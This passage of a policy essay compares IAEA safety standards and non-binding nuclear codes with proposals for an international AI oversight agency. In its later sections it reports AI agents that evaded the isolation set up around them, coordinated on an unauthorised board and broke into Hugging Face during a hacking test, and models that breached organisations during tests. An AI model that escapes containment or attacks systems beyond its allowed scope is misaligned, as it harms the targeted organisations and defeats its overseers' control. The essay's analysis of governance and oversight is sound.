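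However, states do not always agree on a text just because it would limit their legal freedom very little. They evidently also need some reason to want it. In 2009 an international conference in Tarragona recognised the potential benefit of a binding agreement on scrap metal that contains radioactive material. Experts met three times from 2011 to 2013 and drafted a non-binding code instead. The IAEA published the draft in 2014, but its governing bodies never adopted it, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022). Member states also failed to agree on a planned code about refusals to carry radioactive cargo, and the organisers turned to a joint statement that individual countries could sign, World Nuclear News reported.

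### The Code of Conduct on radioactive sources

The Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources covers the three most dangerous of the IAEA's five categories of source. These sources are sealed capsules of radioactive material, such as those in cancer treatment machines and weld inspection equipment. The Code is not part of the safety standards series, but it relies on those standards and is also non-binding.

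Governments became concerned in the 1990s after lost and abandoned radioactive sources had injured and killed people. In early 1999 a group of experts suggested that a new international undertaking might be a convention. Discussion in the IAEA's Board indicated that a code was the form most states could accept. Experts drafted one in 2000 but could not agree on national registers of sources or on duties for exporting states.

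After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments also worried that terrorists might use a radioactive source in a "dirty bomb", an explosive that spreads radioactive material. By August 2002 negotiators had agreed that states should keep registers of the most dangerous sources and require special authorisation for exporting them. The Board approved the revised Code in September 2003. The new threat had made governments willing to accept advice that they had resisted two years earlier. How little sovereignty states gave up cannot explain this change, because the Code was non-binding both before and after the attacks.

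Some governments wanted binding rules. In April 2001 participants at an African workshop called on the IAEA to create a forum where African countries could consider the Code and give it "a legally binding effect". Abbott and Snidal's theory allows for this, since weaker states may value hard law as a restraint on stronger ones. A country that imports sources and has few inspectors could benefit if exporters were legally required to check where their products go.

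A government commits itself to the Code by writing to the Director General that it supports the Agency's efforts and is "working toward following" the guidance. The General Conference, which created this procedure, specified that the list of states that had written had "no legal force". Governments may share their experience of implementing the Code at meetings every three years, but they need not submit a report, and the chair's summary does not name individual countries. The latest meeting opened at the IAEA on 6 July 2026.

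Trade gives the Code some practical force. Under supplementary guidance, a state that exports the most dangerous sources should first satisfy itself, as far as practicable, that the importing country can manage them properly. Exporters have no common method for checking this, but a hospital that needs a new source still has a reason to want its government to look reliable. By spring 2021, 145 states had named a contact person for imports and exports, while 140 had made a political commitment to the Code. Some governments apparently wanted a contact in place for shipments before they made that commitment.

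### Has the Code outperformed a treaty?

Tonhauser, the IAEA lawyer, argued in 2009 that states' adherence to non-binding instruments was "sometimes even more successful" than adherence to treaties. He pointed out that 94 states had committed themselves to the Code since 2003, while only 10 had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the same period. The treaty database lists 8 rather than 10, but the gap is large either way.

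The comparison is misleading because the Convention had already been open for nine years when the Code began. By September 2003 the Convention had 55 parties, including every IAEA member with an operating nuclear power plant except India, so most of the countries it was written for had already joined. A fairer comparison would measure each instrument over the same length of time from its start.

| | Code of Conduct | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
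| --- | --- | --- |
| Open to states since | September 2003 | September 1994 |
| Joined between September 2003 and March 2009 | 94 | 8 (10 according to Tonhauser) |
| Joined in its own first five and a half years | 94 | 53 |
| Latest total | 153 (August 2025) | 98 (April 2026) |
| Added since March 2009 | 59 | 35 |
| How a government joins | Sends a letter | Ratifies or accedes to a treaty |

On this basis the Code's lead shrinks from roughly ten to one to less than two to one. The difference in subject could explain much of the remaining gap. Most countries use radioactive sources in medicine or industry, but only about thirty operate nuclear power plants. A government with hospitals but no reactors has an obvious use for the Code and much less reason to take a reactor treaty through parliament.

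Tonhauser's third figure also weakens his argument. By his count, 47 states joined the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a binding treaty, in the same period. That was almost five times as many as joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, even though the physical protection treaty was older. Concern about terrorism after 2001 probably drew states to both the physical protection treaty and the Code, whether or not the text was binding.

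Disused radioactive sources allow a closer comparison, because both a treaty and a non-binding text cover them. The Joint Convention of 1997, which deals mainly with spent fuel and radioactive waste, obliges its roughly 90 parties to manage disused sealed sources safely. The IAEA approved more detailed, non-binding guidance in 2017, and 75 countries had committed to it by a later IAEA count. The guidance gained support faster, but fewer countries have committed to it than have joined the treaty.

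Legal form still matters in individual cases. The Philippines signed the Convention on Nuclear Safety in October 1994 and has not ratified it, but it has committed to the Code. VCDNP's *Expanding Access to Peaceful Uses*, an account of a discussion at a Vienna research centre, describes the Philippine Nuclear Research Institute as having a mandate both to promote and to regulate nuclear technology. Article 8 of the Convention would oblige the country to separate those functions effectively. By sending a letter about the Code, the Philippines could support similar goals without first taking on a treaty duty to reorganise. This may not be why it has not ratified the Convention, but it shows how a state can commit to a non-binding text before it is ready for the treaty.

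The number of letters is a poor guide to how well countries control their sources. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency volume reports that some countries had carried out the Code's main provisions without making the commitment, because officials had failed to interest their governments. Other countries may have sent the letter and done little. The chapter, written by IAEA staff, says that accidents and other incidents involving sources fell significantly over two decades. Better technology and national laws could also have contributed to that fall. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, was more critical, warning in its nuclear security index that a determined terrorist would face very low barriers unless the law required adequate protection of sources (NTI, 2023).

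### Managed compliance

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states tend to obey treaties, even without much threat of punishment, for three reasons. Following an agreed rule saves officials from weighing the advantages and disadvantages again for each decision. States help to negotiate treaties and seldom agree to something against their interests. Governments also generally accept that they ought to keep their promises.

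Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes attribute treaty violations more often to unclear wording, lack of capacity and the time it takes to change domestic practice than to deliberate cheating. They therefore recommend that other states respond with reporting, review, discussion and technical help. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they added that most states depend on being members in good standing of international organisations, which makes persistent criticism hard to ignore.

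Their theory concerns treaties, but it also describes the nuclear safety system well. The Vienna Declaration's wording leaves unclear how it applies to old reactors, Viet Nam has lacked the capacity to finish its monitoring network, and the Netherlands needed time to adopt the quality assurance code. Fines would not have solved any of these problems. The follow-up missions to Britain, Belgium and the United States also support the theory, since together the three countries closed most of their recommendations without the threat of sanctions.

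### Does high compliance only show shallow demands?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) challenged this reading in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that states usually comply with treaties and that punishment is rare, but argued that this is mostly because treaties require little. They defined the "depth" of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, so a state can comply perfectly with a shallow agreement while changing almost nothing.

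They argue that a government keeps a promise if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. A deeper agreement normally costs more to carry out, so governments gain more by breaking it, and only a larger penalty will make them comply. Suppose a government would pay up to $50 million per reactor to avoid criticism from its peers. It would accept an upgrade that cost $30 million per reactor, roughly what American utilities expected to spend after Fukushima, but refuse one that cost $220 million, roughly the French figure, unless it had some other reason to want it.

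Much of the nuclear record fits this objection, including the widespread claims of alignment with the Vienna Declaration, Canada's invitation to a review team and the NRC's process maps. In each case the state complied, but it may have done much the same without the international text.

The clearest examples of costly change involved stronger pressure from bodies other than the IAEA. The EU made the reactor closures in Eastern Europe a condition of membership, and the shutdown at Sendai followed from the Japanese regulator's legal powers.

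It is harder to tell which explanation fits Western European regulators. The Dutch regulator wrote some of their post-Fukushima reference levels into the Borssele licence, although no one could have punished it for refusing. A supporter of Chayes and Chayes could call this deep cooperation without enforcement. Downs and his co-authors could reply that the regulators wanted the changes anyway after three reactors melted down, so the agreement was shallower than it looks. Both readings are possible because no one can observe what the Dutch regulator would have done without the agreement.

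A better test would follow a government that argued against a standard and then had to decide whether to adopt it. Canada and the United States, for example, wanted SSR-6 to keep the old limits for six medical substances. If either country adopts the corrected limits in its rules for domestic shipments, which no foreign port can turn away, it will have made a change that it resisted and that trade did not force on it.

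## What the nuclear record suggests for an international AI agency

Since 2023, politicians, researchers and the heads of technology companies have proposed an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) modelled on the IAEA. Most have in mind the IAEA's inspections, which are part of its safeguards and rest on treaty duties. Few mean its safety standards, which states are free to ignore. An AI agency modelled on IAEA inspections could not start work until governments accepted a binding duty, while one modelled on the standards could start with volunteers but would depend on national regulators to give its standards force.

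### Who has proposed what

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held up the IAEA as a model for an AI agency in June 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea of an AI watchdog, according to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023). Under OpenAI's proposal, as described by Quartz, companies would first list requirements that countries might implement. The agency would concentrate on threats to human existence and let national governments decide matters such as what an AI may say. In February 2026, Altman again cited the IAEA when he suggested a similar body to coordinate AI regulation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026).

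Researchers have concentrated on inspection. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that most proposals also include setting safety standards and sharing the benefits of AI, but it presents the IAEA as useful mainly as a model for verifying agreements. In its cases, Iran's nuclear programme and chemical weapons in Syria and Russia, the great powers largely decided whether a violation had consequences. The longer study behind the article, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), compares security agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and on exports. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses, and takes no position on whether an AI agency should exist.

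*Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) is an exception because it starts from the IAEA's work on nuclear safety and argues for common safety norms for AI.

The idea gained political support on 21 September 2026, when 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time. The leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement, and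 the leaders did not define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

Two days later Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards, verification and a system for reporting serious incidents. He wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*.

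The latest proposal is closer to the IAEA's safety standards than to its inspections. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Instead of a treaty, the organisers wanted common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*.

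### What an agency could offer in return for compliance

When the IAEA assists a project, it can require the state to apply its standards to that project. An AI agency could set similar conditions when it provides computing power, training or testing equipment. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, the processors that run most advanced AI, to give countries a basic level of computing power. An agency that ran these pools could require users to test their systems and report failures. The UN already supports a network of 27 centres that help countries build AI expertise, and Guterres has proposed a fund for the same purpose, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

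These conditions would not reach the leading developers, just as the IAEA's assistance contracts never reached the leading nuclear powers. OpenAI, for example, does not need a regional pool of processors. Poorer countries that disliked the conditions might also find another supplier. American officials promoted exports of chips, cloud computing and models at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

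Leading developers lack reliable knowledge of what their rivals are doing. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage proposed auditing everyone with very large amounts of computing power against minimum safety and security standards. Each developer would then know the others were doing at least the basics, and would feel less pressure to cut corners. Altman and Amodei have both said their companies would slow down if safety required it. They would give up less by slowing down if they knew their competitors were under the same constraint.

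An AI agency meant to reassure developers about their competitors would need nearly all the leading developers from the start. An audit of OpenAI would reassure Anthropic only about OpenAI, and if one major American or Chinese company stayed out, the others would have much less reason to accept the agency's conditions. The IAEA, however, could build up its assistance one contract at a time, because a state can use the reactor fuel it receives whatever its neighbours do.

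### Which border could stop a non-compliant system?

The transport rules for radioactive material work partly because a port, an airline or a foreign authority can refuse a package. In AI, the things that cross borders are chips, access to models over the internet, and copies of the models.

Chips are the easiest to stop. Brundage argued that their supply is easier to monitor than nuclear supply because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Backovsky and Bryson noted in *Going Nuclear?* that American export controls on chips already resemble those on some nuclear equipment.

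However, chip controls let the supplier refuse a sale, whereas any country on a package's route may be able to turn it away. The United States could use chip controls to enforce norms on foreign developers, but most other countries would have no similar leverage over American developers. The Netherlands, whose prime minister signed the September statement, could in theory restrict ASML's exports. That would be a very blunt response to a missed safety test, since one machine makes chips for many customers and developers may use those chips for years.

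Cloud access is a closer match. A government could ban companies from selling its residents the use of a model without a recognised test certificate, much as some packages of radioactive material need approval from every country they enter. A developer might comply to keep access to a market as large as the European Union. This would require an agreed test, a trusted body to issue certificates, and government officials who could recognise a poor certificate.

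Even then, the refusal might come too late. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were not on sale abroad, so a customs-style check would not have stopped them. A radioactive package has to get past foreign officials before it can harm people in their country, but an AI system can reach foreign computers while its developer is still testing it.

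Refusing models that lack a certificate is least effective when developers publish them for anyone to download. A hosting site can reject such a model, but people who already have a copy can pass it on. Governments also disagree about whether to discourage these releases. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called on countries to promote open-source AI, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

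### Peer review among rivals

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report on plants whose operators must answer to a national regulator. A similar review for AI would require developers to report to their own governments first. Otherwise, a national report could contain little more than what developers chose to publish.

Krawec noted that since 2019 it has become common for companies to publish system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, risks and test results. She suggested that developers add known misuse, outside audits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She rated this as moderately feasible because it depends on the companies' consent. She gave a low feasibility rating to compulsory lists of all the hardware in a data centre, which would require a central body with the power to demand them.

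Commercial secrecy would be a greater problem for AI than it is for reactors. A regulator that describes ageing pumps gives a foreign competitor little advantage, but a detailed account of how testers got around a model's safeguards could help both competitors and attackers. Confidential meetings, which the Convention relies on, would not solve this, because the other governments attending might be the ones a developer least wanted to inform. Chinese officials, for example, might review the American report.

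Governments could exchange test methods, results and basic facts about an incident without revealing a model's internal parameters or how its developer trained it. An agency's staff could also examine more sensitive material and give other states only their conclusions. Such reviews would go well beyond the role of the Convention's secretariat and would borrow from safeguards, where the IAEA keeps states' declarations confidential. Krawec expected developers to be more willing to take part in a scheme with similar confidentiality.

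Reviewers could supplement self-reporting with public sources. Krawec considered the most promising tool to be the IAEA's database of open sources, which collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then check the entries. An independent research group could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company. It would help reviewers notice an incident missing from a national report if someone outside the company had written about it.

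Governments may find it easiest to agree on notifying one another of serious incidents. Within months of Chernobyl, they concluded a treaty on accident notification, but they took eight years to adopt one on preventing accidents. American and Chinese officials discussed an AI notification system before their presidents met in September 2026, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The United States announced an incident channel the day after the meeting, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

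### Which regulators would adopt the norms?

IAEA standards have force mainly because national regulators can write them into rules and licences. Few governments have an equivalent regulator for AI. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* identifies what is missing: a licence and a legal duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

The European Union is the most obvious candidate to adopt an agency's tests. Its AI Act places legal duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a way to demonstrate compliance. EU officials could put the tests into the code without amending the act, much as the NRC draws on IAEA standards in its regulatory guides. California offers another route, because a 2025 state law requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks.

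The British government's AI Security Institute can test models but not license them. The American federal government has worked with leading developers on testing, but it does not license frontier models either. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the Security Council that Americans' own representatives would "legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The United States could still use an international agency's norms voluntarily, as the NRC does with IAEA standards, but it has no federal regulator of frontier models ready to adopt them.

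Many other countries lack the staff. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that rich countries had about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries had six, according to Mediafax. A government could copy an AI testing standard into law and still be unable to judge a developer's results, a problem that countries new to nuclear power can also face. But most of these countries have no frontier developer to supervise, so their regulators would be more likely to use the norms to decide whether a hospital or bank may rely on a foreign system.

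The leaders who signed the September statement would probably be among the first to adopt an agency's norms, but the leading American and Chinese developers are outside their jurisdiction. Early uptake could therefore be widespread but change little about how companies build the most capable models.

### Rules that take years and models that change in months

The latest revision of SSR-6 took about four years from the IAEA's request for proposals, and the NRC took eight years to approve the previous edition. AI capabilities have changed far more quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. The best AI model at the time scored 0.5%. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions on 3 September, less than six months later.

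Another measure is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. As an illustration, not a forecast, that rate would produce twelve doublings during one SSR-6 revision, an increase of about 4,000-fold. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its existing tasks could not reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours.

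A comparison with risk thresholds may be more useful for an agency meant to convene states when models cross them. OpenAI first treated a new model as "High" risk in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Seven months later, on 1 September, it placed GPT-6 Astra in the "Critical" category, according to *Path to Astra*. The NRC's commissioners took nineteen months to vote on a finished transport text.

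An AI agency could avoid some of this delay by keeping its general objectives in a stable document and its tests in guidance that experts can change quickly, as the parties to the Convention do with their reporting guidance. Even the two-year cycle of the maritime code would be slow for a test that a new model can make obsolete in months.

Faster drafting would also give governments less time to consult, and the people best placed to propose a test at short notice would often work for the developers. An industry body submitted more proposals for the new SSR-6 than any state did, even though states had years to prepare. Much of the American delay also had domestic causes, which an international agency can do little about.

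Guterres's one-year deadline is realistic for a set of principles. IAEA members endorsed an action plan just over six months after the Fukushima accident, and the Board approved a stronger code on radioactive sources about two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Detailed tests that work in practice would probably take longer, because someone first has to establish what they measure.

### After Fukushima and after the Hugging Face attack

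The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), OpenAI had tried to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

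Supporters of the September statement cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to act, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. On 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* described the accord as mainly self-regulation.

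After Fukushima, governments also began with voluntary measures, and in 2015 they chose a political declaration over a binding amendment. The United States opposed a stronger international duty in both cases. At the Security Council in 2026, Kratsios said the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". Its position on the Convention had been milder, since it remained a party and helped negotiate the declaration.

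The resemblance is weaker at the national level. While diplomats argued about the Convention, Japan replaced its regulator, the EU passed a binding directive, and national authorities ordered work at existing plants. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, but the company chose to do this, and no American regulator could have forced it to by suspending a licence. AI safety therefore depends more on the voluntary accord than nuclear safety did on the Vienna Declaration.

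The scale of harm also differed. The Fukushima accident forced a mass evacuation, and television viewers around the world saw the reactor buildings explode. An intrusion into a company's computers is much less visible, so it may not put as much pressure on legislators. It is too early to compare the results fully, since the debate over the Convention lasted almost four years.

### Objections to the parallel and the replies

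Several nuclear specialists, including Ian Stewart and Matt Korda, have advised against modelling AI governance closely on the nuclear system. Some objections apply mainly to inspection. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. RSIS wrote in 2023 that an ordinary office can hide criminal use of AI, whereas a nuclear power plant is a massive structure.

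Backovsky and Bryson replied that AI is physical too, since computation needs chips, space and energy. This answers the objection well for the largest data centres but poorly for small projects and copied models. Brundage, who supports an agency, accepted that inspectors might track the ten largest data centres but struggle with the top thousand. They might also miss a company switching off a safety feature, a change that could take minutes. The objection is weaker against safety standards, because a regulator can apply them to known companies without first finding every secret project.

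A more serious difficulty for a standards agency is that there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system is safe. The IAEA can express a worker's radiation exposure in millisieverts and set a limit, but AI test results can depend heavily on the test conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions and, on the same day, 99.9% with a setup that used features OpenAI had designed. ARC-AGI-3 measures problem-solving, not safety, but a safety test could have the same weakness if developers helped choose its conditions.

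Supporters can reply that many nuclear standards are not numerical. The IAEA asks for independent regulators, regular safety reviews and a "sufficiently long" time for operators to respond to a fault. An AI agency could similarly require outside evaluation before release, secure test environments and prompt incident reports. Brundage also expected broad agreement on a few outcomes, such as preventing AI from escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons.

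This reply works for procedures, but it leaves the hardest decision to the evaluator. Nuclear engineers can often explain why a backup pump will cool a reactor, whereas AI evaluators may see a model behave well in a test without knowing why it did or whether it will elsewhere. An agency that certified a procedure could give the public more confidence in the model than the evidence justified.

Because few private companies develop frontier AI, an agency would have few to watch and could cover much of the frontier by persuading only some of them. But each company would have great influence over the drafting of standards, and states without a developer would have little expertise of their own. The inspection body that American utilities set up after Three Mile Island is a partial precedent. Like the utilities, AI companies might come to fear one another's accidents, but they also compete to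 release better models, while many of the utilities had their own service areas and did not compete for customers.

Rivalry between states may be the largest obstacle. Trump, who prefers to call AI "superintelligence", told the General Assembly in September 2026, "Whoever wins, superintelligence wins". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, answered at the Security Council that the race was "the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The nuclear record gives him some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union joined the IAEA during the Cold War and their experts later worked on the same safety standards.

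That cooperation, however, concerned civil reactors and largely excluded military ones. Governments cannot separate civilian from military AI so easily, since the same model may write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. A state might accept safety rules for civilian use but exempt its armed forces, as the Convention exempts military reactors. The exemption would make agreement easier but could leave some of the most dangerous uses outside the rules.

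It is hard to separate the effect of the IAEA's standards on nuclear safety from that of national regulators, better technology and operators' own fear of accidents. Brundage credited the IAEA with helping the world avoid another accident on the scale of Chernobyl, but that is too generous to use as evidence for an AI agency. Fukushima received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international accident scale, although it released much less radioactive material.

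### Designs each side could accept

The governments and companies involved disagree most about who should check compliance. The table is partly inferred from their public statements in 2026, because none has published a full design it would accept.

| Side | Likely to accept | Likely to resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders behind the September statement | A new institution with standards, verification and capability thresholds | Leaving safety tests to companies alone |
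| US government | Shared best practices, voluntary declarations and an incident channel with China | A global regulator or international inspections |
| Chinese government | Oversight within the UN and help for poorer countries | Technical standards set by a group of American allies |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Common tests and incident reporting that also cover competitors | Duties that their rivals escape |
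| Sceptics of a broad agency | A narrow body with a specific task | A general mandate over all AI |

The first group is somewhat flexible about form. According to DCNews, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, preferred an IAEA-like body within the UN but wanted to keep other options open, partly so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN. Støre saw a role for the G7 and for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Moving the work to the G7, which China does not belong to, could therefore gain American support but lose Chinese participation.

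The designs share voluntary test methods, incident notification and technical help. A small secretariat could maintain the tests, and foreign experts could review a national authority at its request, as they do on IRRS missions. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns against a broad agency without a specific mandate, a problem that an agency limited to these functions would largely avoid. Such an agency would also suit regulators who want to save work or need outside support for a demand they already plan to make.

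The United States might not agree even to this. When governments founded the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, the first Trump administration insisted on terms that kept the partnership from developing high-level norms, according to Backovsky and Bryson. In 2026 the United States endorsed the non-binding declaration from the New Delhi summit, but Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". The United States might accept a catalogue of tests as best practice if countries could use or ignore it, but could reject the same catalogue if the EU made it a condition of selling models in Europe.

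Supporters of inspection would consider the voluntary version too weak, since a developer could decline the tests or withhold the results. Inspection would require a treaty that both the United States and China accepted, access to data centres, and rules for protecting secrets. Governments could start the voluntary body without settling those questions and add inspection later, as they did for IAEA safeguards through the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Until then, the agency's norms would bind American developers only where a government adopted them and could use its market or its control of supplies to make those companies comply.
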